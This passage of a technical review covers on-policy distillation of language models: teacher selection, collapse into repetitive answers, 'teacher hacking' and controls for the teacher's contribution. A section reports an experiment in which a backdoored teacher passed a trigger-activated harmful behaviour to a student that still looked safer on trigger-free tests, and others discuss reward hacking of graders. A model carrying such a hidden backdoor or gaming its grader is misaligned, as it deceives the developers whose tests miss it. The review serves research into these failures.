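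Another experiment changed the teacher's confidence directly. The teacher was a copy of the student, DeepSeek 1.5B, which normally teaches nothing. The experiment adjusted the copy's confidence at every token to match JustRL-1.5B's entropy, without changing the order in which it ranked the tokens. The student gained 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 from JustRL-1.5B itself. If JustRL-1.5B is more confident overall, some of the 2.2-point gain may come from that general increase in confidence. A control that changed the copy's confidence equally at every token would test this.

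Finally, they compared five predictors on ten pairs, with five teachers for each of two students. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy a developer would lose by picking the teacher that each measure ranked first:

| Measure, and the direction taken as better | Rank correlation with gain | Loss, DeepSeek 1.5B | Loss, Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy correlation, lower | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
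| Top-16 overlap, lower | 0.49 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Difference in average entropy, larger | 0.20 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Teacher's accuracy, higher | −0.01 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Teacher's size, larger | −0.61 | 10.8 | 10.2 |

Lower overlap counts as better here, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with their two 4-billion-parameter teachers. Both results make sense if a teacher can be either too similar to the student or too different. But then overlap alone can't predict whether a teacher will work well, because the developer doesn't know whether its overlap is above or below the best value.

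Entropy correlation has the same weakness in principle. A teacher that was uncertain at random tokens would have a correlation near zero, and the rule would rank it first. The measure works here because all the teachers were fairly similar to their students. Four of the ten pairs also appear in the experiments that led Yang and colleagues to the measure, so the near-perfect result needs to be repeated on new models.

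A developer could have ranked these teachers almost as well from their training history. DeepSeek 1.5B gained 11.0 and 8.1 points from the two teachers of its own size, and 0.2 to 3.5 points from the 7-billion-parameter ones. Qwen3-1.7B gained 15.3 and 8.8 points from the two 4-billion-parameter teachers with further reinforcement learning, 5.1 from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that also had it, and 2.3 and 0.5 from the two without it. A good first guess for a teacher is therefore a model close to the student in size and origin that has since had more reinforcement learning.

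A teacher's accuracy and size predict the student's results well when all the teachers share a family and a training recipe. When Bao and colleagues left out one model size at a time, their formula predicted the missing results with a typical error of 1.7 points.

Measures based on whether the scores favor correct answers have been less useful for choosing a teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* subtracts the average score in wrong answers from the average in correct ones. The teacher that did best started with a negative value, so this measure would have ruled it out before training. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* compares the update from a teacher's scores with the one that would most increase the student's chance of success. This comparison is more relevant to a developer's choice, but it requires 45,000 to 200,000 extra student answers per question. Calculating the difference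 between the teacher's and student's predictions takes much less computation, but its correlation with this measure was below 0.05.

A short trial run can also be a misleading way to choose a teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, students of the two weakest teachers made the fastest early gains on easier problems but then stopped improving on harder ones.

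## When agreement with the teacher rises and the student gets worse

Training lowers the student's disagreement with the chosen teacher, and premise 5 holds that this makes whole answers better. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" in contrast to reward models, networks trained to grade answers. Students often learn to write bad answers that a reward model grades highly, which researchers call reward hacking. But the claim covers only behavior that is desirable by the teacher's scores.

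The student can match a flawed teacher and pick up its faults. It might also score well by writing text that the teacher would rarely write but on which the two models agree. This can't happen if the reverse KL is zero at every prefix the student can reach, because the student then chooses every token with the same probabilities as the teacher. But training only reaches a low average reverse KL, which doesn't rule out such text.

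### Runaway length and repetition

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, in three pairings with 7-billion-parameter teachers. Accuracy rose at first in all three. Then, within about 30 updates, nearly every answer began running to the length limit, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped suddenly. The share of answers with severe repetition rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%. An answer counted as severely repetitive if a compression program could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold. The average score per token rose sharply at the same time, so a developer watching only that number would have thought training was going well.

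*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* reports an even more extreme case, with Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *Gains and Collapse* tested the models on three years of AIME problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers that hit the limit | Severe repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
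| Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student's accuracy went up, so training did teach it something. But it also picked up a habit that the teacher doesn't have.

Very little measured disagreement is needed for this. If the student hits the limit in 99.4% of answers and the teacher in 2.1%, the reverse KL over whole answers must be at least:

0.994 × ln(0.994/0.021) + 0.006 × ln(0.006/0.979) ≈ 3.8

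That averages less than 0.0005 per token over 8,160 tokens. The real disagreement was probably larger, but a student that almost never stops could still have an average this low.

### Why repeated text scores well

Text that has repeated a sentence several times usually repeats it again, so a good predictor learns to expect another repeat. *Mismatch Matters* measured the effect by building prefixes that repeated loops from student answers different numbers of times. Sixteen repeats cut the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and the teacher also became more certain of the next token. When the teacher continued real loops from the student's answers, always choosing its most likely token, it kept the loop going 93% of the time. During training, the share of student answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one answer contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

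Close agreement explains why training fails to remove loops, but not why it creates more of them. Luo and colleagues suggest that it creates more because repeated tokens score higher. After the collapse, these tokens made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average score was four to nine times that of other tokens.

Repeated tokens can have high scores even though a student's average score at any prefix can't be above zero. Suppose that at the end of each round of a loop, the student starts another round with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Repeating then scores +0.17 and leaving scores −1.39, for an average of −0.14. The tokens inside loops have positive scores because they come only from the times the student didn't leave. Training makes leaving rarer, and a student that matches the teacher here stays for another 19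 rounds on average, compared with 4 before. The extra rounds raise the teacher's probability of repeating even further.

This student is accurately copying the teacher's predictions for text that is stuck in a loop. The teacher almost never starts a loop by itself, but it may still be bad at ending one.

Another possible cause is disagreement over the token that marks the end of an answer, which *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) links to growing length. If the teacher ends its answers with a different token from the student's, the student's token will score badly, and the student may learn not to stop.

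### Same teacher, different outcome

*Gains and Collapse* also scored the student's answers before distillation. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the answers with the highest average scores were shorter and more often correct, and distillation worked. With Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring answers were long, repetitive and almost always wrong.

The ranking is partly a result of averaging. Tokens deep inside a loop score close to zero, so a long loop pulls an answer's average up towards zero, however bad the start of the answer was. The ranking therefore doesn't prove that the updates favor loops.

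Experiments that changed the training give better evidence. When the researchers ignored every answer that hit the length limit, the student recovered from the collapse, and its average accuracy on four competitions was 13.2% instead of 10.2%. Only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training in this run. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. A student that first went through supervised fine-tuning never collapsed and reached 16.4%, though it also benefited from the extra training.

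Luo and colleagues tried a different remedy. They penalized the student for moving away from its starting point and mixed in worked solutions to the same problems. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying worked solutions only | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| With the penalty and worked solutions | 36.1% | 47.6% |

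In a test with another teacher, the penalty alone raised the smaller student's average from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the worked solutions raised it further to 35.7%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than either teacher, wrote those solutions, so some of the gain may come from better examples rather than from preventing loops.

All of these experiments used small students and mathematics problems, so they don't show how often large models collapse or whether collapse also happens in other subjects.

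### Teacher hacking

Repetition is easy to spot, but a student could also drift from good behavior while its text still looks normal. Measuring that drift requires a standard of good behavior. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) used a third model, the oracle, as the standard. They trained a teacher and a student on some of the oracle's answers, then distilled the teacher into the student. Throughout, they measured the student's distance from the teacher, which any developer could do, and from the oracle, which has no equivalent in real training.

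Teacher hacking is when a student gets closer to the teacher while getting further from the truth. In one experiment, this happened when the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of teacher answers. Its distance from the oracle, which represented the truth, first fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. Both distances were measured on prompts that the student hadn't trained on, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting, where the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

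The effect didn't appear when every batch used fresh answers, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. Stopping after one to three passes over the fixed answers also prevented it. For the same total number of answers, using fewer prompts and more answers to each made the hacking worse.

This result favors on-policy distillation, which uses fresh answers by default. But it doesn't contradict the collapses, because the experiments were quite different. Tiapkin and colleagues used T5 students and teachers with at most 800 million parameters, mainly with forward KL, on tasks such as summarization and translation, where shorter texts leave less room for loops. The teacher and student had also learned from the same oracle, so the student's text was probably familiar to the teacher.

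Their definition covers both gaming the teacher and copying it faithfully. They point out that it would also apply to a student that starts out closer to the truth than its teacher. In Li and colleagues' reverse distillation, for example, JustRL-1.5B lost its gains from reinforcement learning by matching its own earlier version.

### A better teacher that lowers the student's reward

A student can get worse even without loops, odd prefixes or sampling noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this with a choice between three options. The paper studies self-distillation, but the calculation works for any fixed teacher.

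Suppose the options are three answers to an exam question, worth 1 mark, half a mark and nothing:

| Answer | Student | Teacher | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mark | 5% | 30% | +1.79 |
| Half a mark | 45% | 5% | −2.20 |
| No marks | 50% | 65% | +0.26 |

The student averages 0.275 marks and the teacher 0.325. The teacher scores higher because it gives the full answer more often, although it also gives the worthless answer more often.

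Agrawal and colleagues consider an idealized small step that lowers reverse KL. It changes each answer's probability in proportion to that probability and to how far the answer's score is above the student's average score, which is −0.77 here. For a step of size η, the probability of the full answer changes by +0.128η, the half-mark answer by −0.643η and the worthless answer by +0.515η. The student's average mark therefore changes by (0.128 − 0.643/2)η, or about −0.19η. Most of the probability lost by the half-mark answer goes to the worthless answer because it was ten times as common as the full answer to begin with. An ordinary gradient step on the three logits also lowers the average mark.

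The proof covers one small step. If the student keeps going and can copy the teacher exactly, it passes through these stages, with the distance measured in log-probabilities:

| Position | 1 mark | Half a mark | No marks | Average mark | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 0.275 | 0.77 |
| A quarter of the way | 9.0% | 29.8% | 61.2% | 0.239 | 0.39 |
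| Halfway | 14.5% | 17.8% | 67.7% | 0.234 | 0.15 |
| Three quarters | 21.6% | 9.8% | 68.6% | 0.265 | 0.03 |
| Same as the teacher | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 0.325 | 0 |

The student ends up better than it started, but its average mark returns to its starting level only after training has removed about 97% of the reverse KL. If training stops earlier, or the student is too small to copy the teacher that closely, it stays worse than before training.

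The example needs at least three options. With only two, a better teacher must give the better option more probability than the student does, so a step towards the teacher always helps. *CoCA* (2026) extends the example to any larger vocabulary by splitting the worthless answer into many worthless ones. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) uses another small counterexample to show that adding an outcome reward to training doesn't restore the guarantee that a step towards the teacher helps. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the practical version of the problem, in which a student writes a correct answer that the teacher would have been unlikely to write and then unlearns it.

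Forward KL avoids this failure. Under the same kind of idealized step, each probability moves in a straight line towards the teacher's, so a tenth of the way there the student already averages 0.28 marks. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step of this kind always helps if the teacher is better on average, provided that the mix of prefixes stays fixed and the student can represent a move in the teacher's direction. Their method combines forward KL with credit for later disagreement. On four sets of science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with this method, against 73.0% with self-distillation using reverse KL. The methods differ in both the direction of KL and the credit for later disagreement, so this doesn't show how much forward KL contributed.

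They also give a two-step example in which scoring each token separately earns a reward of 1/3 and whole-answer training earns 2/5. This example is less convincing because the result depends on which token gets the reward. Whole-answer training makes the student avoid a first token after which it can't match the teacher, and the example puts the reward on one of the other tokens. If the reward were on the avoided token instead, whole-answer training would earn 1/5 and scoring each token separately would still earn 1/3.

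The proofs don't show how often this happens in real training. The three-answer example works only if the teacher gives both the best and the worst answers more often than the student does. A teacher might do this if it takes more ambitious approaches, which sometimes succeed and sometimes fail completely.

### Fewer ways to answer

Average accuracy can also rise while the student loses some of the variety in its answers. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen3-8B teacher with a distilled student of 1.7 billion parameters on AIME problems. Tokens where the model was very uncertain, with an entropy of at least 1.0, made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens and only 6.8% of the student's. Such tokens are often points where a solution could go several ways. The comparison doesn't include the student before distillation, so it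 doesn't show how much of the gap training caused.

Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives unstable training signals when the teacher is uncertain. They tested this with a toy student choosing among 80 options. The student's top option changed about 7 times during training with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one. But the uncertain teacher's top options were nearly equal by design, so small random errors could easily reorder them, and switching between such options may do little harm.

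Their remedy keeps the usual update everywhere and adds forward KL at tokens where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, which is about 15–20% of them. The table shows the improvement over standard on-policy distillation across six mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Student | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | +1.16 | +1.37 |
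| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The larger gains over eight attempts are what one would expect if the student's answers were more varied. But three of the benchmarks are small, and solving seven more competition problems accounts for more than two thirds of the 5.05-point gain.

Where the student stays uncertain seems to matter. When Jin and colleagues applied forward KL to a random 20% of tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did worse on most benchmarks than with their method. Rewarding high entropy everywhere kept the student's overall entropy about as high as their method did, but the student agreed less with the teacher at the uncertain tokens and was less accurate.

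*Gains and Collapse* tested directly for lost abilities in two successful runs. The initial student solved 73 of 90 AIME problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts per problem. After distillation, with only 256 attempts per problem, it solved 65 of those 73 with one teacher and 63 with the other, and it solved no new ones. So the student became more reliable on problems it could already solve and may have lost a few that it solved only rarely, though it might recover some of them with more attempts.

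### What a flawed teacher passes on

Losing variety can also magnify the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and correctly 40% of the time, and the student can learn only one of the two answers. Always giving the wrong answer has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, while always giving the right one has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. The student with the lower reverse KL is therefore wrong every time. If the percentages were swapped, it would be right every time. Thinking Machines considers it an advantage that reverse KL makes the student learn one specific behavior, and this is an advantage wherever the teacher's most likely answer is correct.

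Still, developers needn't discard every problem the teacher gets wrong. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that a teacher can fail a problem and still give useful scores for much of the student's answer. Its method first trains a student only on problems the teacher solved. It then checks how this training changes the probability of the student's stored answers to the problems the teacher failed, and weights each of those answers accordingly. This improved accuracy by up to 2.7 points over ordinary training on stored answers. The improvement fits Yang and colleagues' finding that problems the teachers had failed were at least as useful for training. These results are about mathematics and programming, where a failed solution can contain many good steps, and they may not apply when the teacher is simply wrong about a fact.

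Someone could also give a teacher a fault on purpose. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which the teacher had a backdoor, meaning it behaved harmfully only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A student that started without the backdoor learned it through on-policy distillation. The student also got better at refusing harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger, so a safety test without the trigger would have shown an improvement.

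In this case, training achieved a low reverse KL as intended, but the teacher was compromised, so the student learned to behave like a compromised model. Limiting the size of extreme scores delayed the transfer of this behavior in some tests but didn't reliably prevent it as training went on.

The attacker had to control both the teacher and the prompts, because the training questions had to contain the trigger. Song and Zheng stress that the attack isn't evidence that backdoors arise on their own when the teacher and prompts are clean. The more realistic danger is to developers who download both a teacher and prompts from sources they haven't checked.

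## How much of the gain depends on the teacher's judgement

Students usually improve under on-policy distillation even though the teacher's scores are only loosely related to whether an answer is correct. A few very useful scores might be enough to explain this, but part of the improvement might happen whatever the teacher predicted.

A student could improve by learning to do something new from the teacher, by becoming more reliable at something it already does some of the time, or merely by no longer writing tokens to which it already gives a low probability. The last change needs no teacher, and it might help because one such token can ruin a long solution.

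In earlier synthetic tests, students learned new skills almost perfectly but few new facts. On AIME problems, however, distilled students solved only problems that the initial student could also solve with enough attempts.

### Replacing the teacher's scores with a constant

In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang argue for the last explanation. They trained a student, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, on mathematics problems. The main teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and they also examined scores from teachers with 30 and 235 billion parameters.

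One experiment examined teachers' scores on the final result in one correct and one wrong student answer to each of 500 problems. A score was counted as noisy if it was negative for a correct result or positive for a wrong one. The smallest teacher's scores were noisy 30.6% of the time, the middle one's 34.7% and the largest one's 50.6%. A coin flip would give 50%. The largest teacher's scores were negative for 97.8% of correct results and 96.6% of wrong ones.

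Students reached about the same accuracy whether they trained on all answers, only on those with noisy scores or only on the rest. But we can infer little about the teacher from this, because the score on a final result is often near zero, as in the ice-cube example, so its sign means little. Students given the noisy answers also still trained on the teacher's scores for all the reasoning that led to the result.

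Ding and Zhang also trained only on the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probability, and the student did about as well as with all tokens. When they replaced the teacher's score on each of those tokens with −0.5, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily and again ended close to that of standard distillation. With a fixed score of +0.2, the student's answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 updates and training collapsed, producing mostly garbled text.

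The least likely fifth of tokens contains much of the teacher's correction, so the success of training on that fifth doesn't itself show that the teacher's judgement matters little. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* shows that the size of a token's update is proportional to the size of its score times (1 − p), where p is the student's probability for the token. Large scores were also more common among unlikely tokens. The result from replacing the score with a constant does challenge the importance of the teacher's judgement, because a constant contains none of the teacher's correction.

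Ding and Zhang developed the constant into on-policy self-adaptation, a method that uses neither a teacher nor correct answers. It penalizes the same fifth of tokens, with scores from −0.5 where the student's entropy is lowest to −1 where it is highest. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.4% to 48.9%. Standard distillation reached 32.1%, and reinforcement learning with an outcome reward reached 34.0%.

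### Why a constant can help

If every token at a prefix gets the same score, the average update is zero. A constant has an effect only when it applies to some of the tokens. Call the penalized tokens L, let P(L) be the student's total probability for them, and let their score be −c. With a step size of 1, the average change in a token's logit is:

token in L: −c × p(v) × [1 − P(L)]

any other token: +c × p(v) × P(L)

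In the earlier three-token example, suppose only C is unlikely enough to be in L. With c = 0.5, C's logit falls by 0.045, while A's rises by 0.030 and B's by 0.015. The teacher's scores lowered A's logit by 0.58 and raised B's by 0.56. The negative constant makes the student more confident in the tokens it already tends to write, even where the teacher would have corrected it. This helps only if the student's likely tokens are better than its unlikely ones. A positive constant has the opposite effect, so each round of answers contains more unlikely tokens, which fits the collapse.

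But removing stray tokens can't be the main reason for the gain. During testing, the student already sampled only from its most likely tokens, with at most 20 candidates and the tail beyond 80% of the probability cut off. Training on only the least likely 10% of tokens, almost none of which were the student's first choice, also worked much worse than training on 20%.

Answer length is a better clue to the source of the gain. After teacher-free training, the student's AIME 2024 answers averaged about 23,200 tokens, up from 4,500, and contained more words such as "wait" and "but". When Ding and Zhang skipped positions where such a word was among the student's five most likely tokens, most of the gain in both length and accuracy disappeared. The formula above doesn't explain this, because where the student is very uncertain, all the likely tokens may be in L, and the average change is then close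 to zero.

Qwen3-1.7B already reasons like this in thinking mode, where it averaged 35.2% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 with no extra training. The teacher-free student averaged 35.8% with thinking mode off. Training seems mostly to have brought back a way of reasoning the student already had.

When Ding and Zhang turned on thinking mode for the trained student, its average rose to 40.7%. But in 32 attempts per problem, it solved only one more of the 90 problems than the untrained student did in the same mode. Training seems to have made the student more reliable, with little sign that it added new ability.

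Olmo3-7B-Think, which reasons at length by default, also gained about 5 points on each competition, so recovering a switched-off mode doesn't explain all of the gains. Ding and Zhang tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and they expect smaller benefits for heavily trained models that are already very confident.

### What changes when the teacher changes

If the gain came only from suppressing unlikely tokens, the choice of teacher should hardly matter. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* trained the same student in nearly the same way as Ding and Zhang, but with two different teachers. The table combines the two sets of results, averaged over the same three competitions:

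| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, thinking mode off | 9.6% | Ding and Zhang |
| None, thinking mode on | 35.2% | Ding and Zhang |
| Teacher-free, entropy-scaled penalties | 35.8% | Ding and Zhang |
| Standard distillation from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.2% | Ding and Zhang |
| Standard distillation from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.6% | *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* |
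| Standard distillation from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 38.5% | *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* |

Changing the teacher changed the student's score by 15 points, although the student of the 8-billion-parameter teacher was also allowed somewhat longer answers in testing. The teacher's predictions clearly affect the result. But the better teacher's student scored less than 3 points higher than the student trained without a teacher, so beating an untrained student is weak evidence that a teacher's predictions were useful.

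Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers but the same loss, and found that some teachers had almost no effect. The training therefore doesn't automatically suppress unlikely tokens. If a teacher gives those tokens about the same probabilities as the student does, their scores are near zero and nothing suppresses them.

The reverse distillation by Li and colleagues, which undid JustRL-1.5B's reinforcement learning, is even harder to explain without the teacher's judgement. If the training rule only made the student more confident, there would be no reason to expect the student to return to its earlier accuracy. Successful students also end up close to their teachers, both in their most likely tokens and in where they are uncertain.

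Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse of their borrowed-confidence experiment, keeping a successful teacher's ranking of tokens but giving it an unsuccessful teacher's confidence. The gain shrank in both model families, but most of it remained. Much of the useful information is therefore in how the teacher ranks tokens, which a constant score can't convey.

*A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) found that in self-distillation the student's improvement grew linearly with the teacher's initial lead in performance. The teacher's accuracy may predict the gain better here than among the varied teachers that Yang and colleagues compared, because the teacher and student are the same network, so differences in habits matter less.

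### Likely tokens and very unlikely ones

Ding and Zhang found that training on the student's most likely tokens brought no noticeable improvement, whether they used the teacher's scores or random numbers. But *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* reports, for the same student and main teacher, that training only on tokens to which the student gave a probability above 0.9 still improved the student substantially, though less than training on all tokens. Suppressing unlikely tokens can't explain that gain. The two sets of tokens may differ in how many have a probability so close to 1 that there is nothing left to correct.

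Likely tokens are more useful than results with the standard loss suggest. The factor (1 − p) shrinks their updates, so tokens with p above 0.9 received only 2.4% of the total update, even though they made up about 72% of those sampled. The alternative loss in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* removes this factor, making the change in the written token's logit proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, it raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 44.4% to 51.8%. Ding and Zhang's constant matched the gain from a teacher's scores under the standard loss, but those scores can produce a larger gain with a different loss.

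However, the student trained with the alternative loss did better without becoming much more like the teacher. Its overlap with the teacher's 20 most likely tokens rose little or not at all, while standard distillation increased that overlap more but improved accuracy less. A large gain therefore evidently doesn't require the student to imitate the teacher closely.

Unlikely tokens also differ in ways that only the teacher's probabilities can show. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) compares two tokens that both score +2.3. One has a probability of 0.08 under the student and 0.8 under the teacher, and the other has 0.0001 and 0.001. Only the first is a likely choice for the teacher. Replacing selected tokens that were at most 1% likely under both models worked better than replacing randomly chosen ones. A useful rule would therefore use the teacher's probability as well as the score. A fixed penalty on unlikely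 tokens would also push down the 0.08 token if it fell in the selected fifth.

### Text from a weaker model

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, kept the strong teacher but had a model weaker than the student write some or all of the training text. Qwen3-0.6B wrote for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, and Qwen3-1.7B wrote for the 4-billion-parameter one. With thinking mode off, average accuracy was:

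| Student and subject | Before | Student's own text | With weaker model's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B, mathematics | 35.7% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| 1.7B, coding | 12.3% | 27.2% | 31.1% |
| 1.7B, science | 30.8% | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| 4B, mathematics | 46.8% | 62.2% | 70.5% |
| 4B, coding | 24.9% | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| 4B, science | 40.4% | 47.8% | 51.2% |

With thinking mode on, the advantage over the student's own text fell to 2.0 points for the smaller student and 1.1 for the larger one, averaged over all benchmarks. The teachers differed between the two modes, but the pattern resembles Ding and Zhang's in that the gains were largest when the student had a stronger mode that was switched off.

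These results raise doubts about premise 1, because the student trained on prefixes it hadn't written. They also raise doubts about whether the gains depend on the teacher continuing each prefix well, because a weaker model presumably makes more mistakes, which should make its text harder for the teacher to judge.

Hwang and colleagues explain the benefit as learning what to avoid. They show that the average score on the weaker model's tokens is negative if that model's predictions are closer to the student's than to the teacher's. A negative average has little effect on the student's own text, where a constant cancels out. On another model's text it doesn't cancel. If that model writes token v with probability n(v), a constant score c changes the token's logit on average by:

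c × [n(v) − p(v)]

When c is negative, this lowers the probability of tokens that the weaker model writes more often than the student does. The student would move away from the weaker model even if every token got the same score. So part of the benefit could again come without token-by-token guidance from the teacher, but Hwang and colleagues did not test a constant score.

They also tested other sources of text, with thinking mode on. Text from models stronger than the student, including the teacher, gave no improvement over the student's own. They then tried making the student write worse. On one set of benchmarks, training on the student's normal text gave an average of 42.9%. Sampling more randomly gave 43.8%, asking for elementary-school solutions gave 43.9%, and skipping three of its layers gave 42.1%. The weaker model's text gave 46.3%, so worse writing alone doesn't explain its higher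 score.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that reverse KL works best with student-written text, while the source of the text matters much less for forward KL. Its experiments varied the text between the student's and the teacher's but didn't include a weaker model's. Both studies are consistent with reverse KL doing worse as the text becomes more like the teacher's.

### A control without the teacher's information

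Any claim that a teacher's guidance caused a gain should be tested against a run without that guidance. The simplest control keeps the same student, source of text, selected tokens and number of updates, but replaces every teacher score with a negative constant. Token selection must not depend on the teacher's probabilities, or the control would still use some information from the teacher. The constant must also apply to only some of the student's tokens, because its average effect would be zero if it applied to all of them.

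The size of the updates needs to match too. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, the alternative loss produced larger updates than the standard one, so a further run scaled them down to the same initial size. Accuracy was 52.6%, slightly higher than without the scaling, which ruled out larger updates as the explanation for the alternative loss's accuracy.

A stricter control would shuffle the teacher's scores among tokens to which the student gave similar probabilities. Unlikely tokens would still get the same mix of penalties and rewards, and updates would stay about the same size, but the scores would no longer match the tokens the teacher gave them to. The difference in accuracy between the real and shuffled runs would measure how much the gain depends on the teacher's judgement of individual tokens.

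## Ways to make the teacher's scores more reliable

A teacher's scores are least reliable late in student answers that have gone wrong. A developer can leave that text unscored, keep the student from writing it, train the teacher to score it better, or use the correct answers to decide which scores to trust. Researchers have tried all four, mostly with small student models and mathematics problems.

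Most of the methods beat standard on-policy distillation in the papers that propose them, but more reliable scores may not be the reason. For example, cutting answers short also leaves little room for loops, and a teacher that writes part of an answer also gives the student an example to copy.

### Scoring only the opening

The simplest remedy is to have the student write only the first part of each answer during training and have the teacher score that part. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* uses this method. In testing, the student writes complete answers.

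Two observations motivated this. The average reverse KL was highest near the start of the student's answers and fell later. Untrained students solved many more AIME problems when they continued from the first few thousand tokens of a teacher's solution, and further teacher tokens helped less.

The table shows results with a Qwen3-8B teacher and two base-model students. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, which the training didn't cover. The last column compares the computation used to train the larger student.

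| Tokens scored in each answer | 8B student, AIME 2024 | 1.7B student, MMLU-Pro | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before distillation) | 5.2% | 9.1% | |
| All, up to 16,384 | 44.2% | 41.3% | 100% |
| First 256 | 30.8% | 1.5% | 2% |
| First 1,024 | 36.5% | 1.9% | 5% |
| First 2,048 | 39.2% | 12.0% | 9% |
| 256 more after each update | 44.0% | 39.4% | 42% |

The paper claims 2 to 47 times less computation, but only the low end of that range comes without a loss of accuracy. Lengthening the scored part during training used 2.4 times less computation, with almost no loss of accuracy for the larger student. Scoring only the first 1,024 tokens used about 20 times less computation but lowered the AIME score by 7.7 points. It also left the smaller student almost unable to answer general-knowledge questions, perhaps because it had learned to start an answer but had become worse at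 continuing one.

*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports better results with a fixed cutoff. Training on answers a tenth of the usual length matched standard distillation, and gradually lengthening the answers made training up to three times more efficient.

*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* compared training on different 1,024-token blocks of the answer and found that the opening block worked best for the larger student. After 30 updates, that student scored 34.8% on AIME 2024 with the opening block, 16.0% with the second, 15.8% with the third, 22.5% with the fourth, and 23.8% with the end of the answer. Training on every token gave 40.0%.

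Training on the opening clearly works better than training on a later block, but these results don't show that the teacher is more reliable there. The student and teacher also disagree most at the opening, so there is more to correct. And a student that trains only on a later block still has to continue from its own poor openings.

The comparison also lacks a control that uses tokens chosen at random from the whole answer. This could do fairly well, since *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* found that a random 1% of tokens gave 27% of the full gain in one pair of models and 57% in the other. A second useful control would stop each answer at a random point, keeping the average length the same as with a fixed cutoff. If that worked as well as the fixed cutoff, the benefit would come from shorter answers and not from where they stop.

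### Using overlap to adjust the training

Zu and colleagues score the first 20% of each answer, so longer answers get more scores. This method saves less computation than stopping early because the student still writes the whole answer.

Their method, O²PD, also changes how it compares the models at each scored token, depending on how many of their 16 most likely tokens they share. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it uses:

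D(α) = 4/(1 − α²) × [1 − Σ p(v)^((1 − α)/2) × q(v)^((1 + α)/2)]

This approaches forward KL as α approaches 1 and reverse KL as α approaches −1. In the earlier three-token example, forward KL is 0.67, reverse KL is 0.83, and D(0) is 0.72. The method moves towards forward KL where overlap is low and towards reverse KL where it is high. Forward KL can teach the student tokens to which the teacher gives high probability but which the student almost never writes. As in Micius-Flash, an extra category collects all the tokens outside the compared set.

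O²PD therefore doesn't use overlap to decide which tokens to trust. It always scores the first 20%.

In three pairs of models, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 1.89, 4.81 and 5.29 points higher than with standard top-k distillation. Almost half of the 4.81-point gain came from OlympiadBench, where standard distillation had lowered the student's score from 28.0% to 18.7%. Zu and colleagues also tested the two changes separately in the pair with the largest gain. Both helped, but the new divergence on whole answers helped more than the standard loss on openings.

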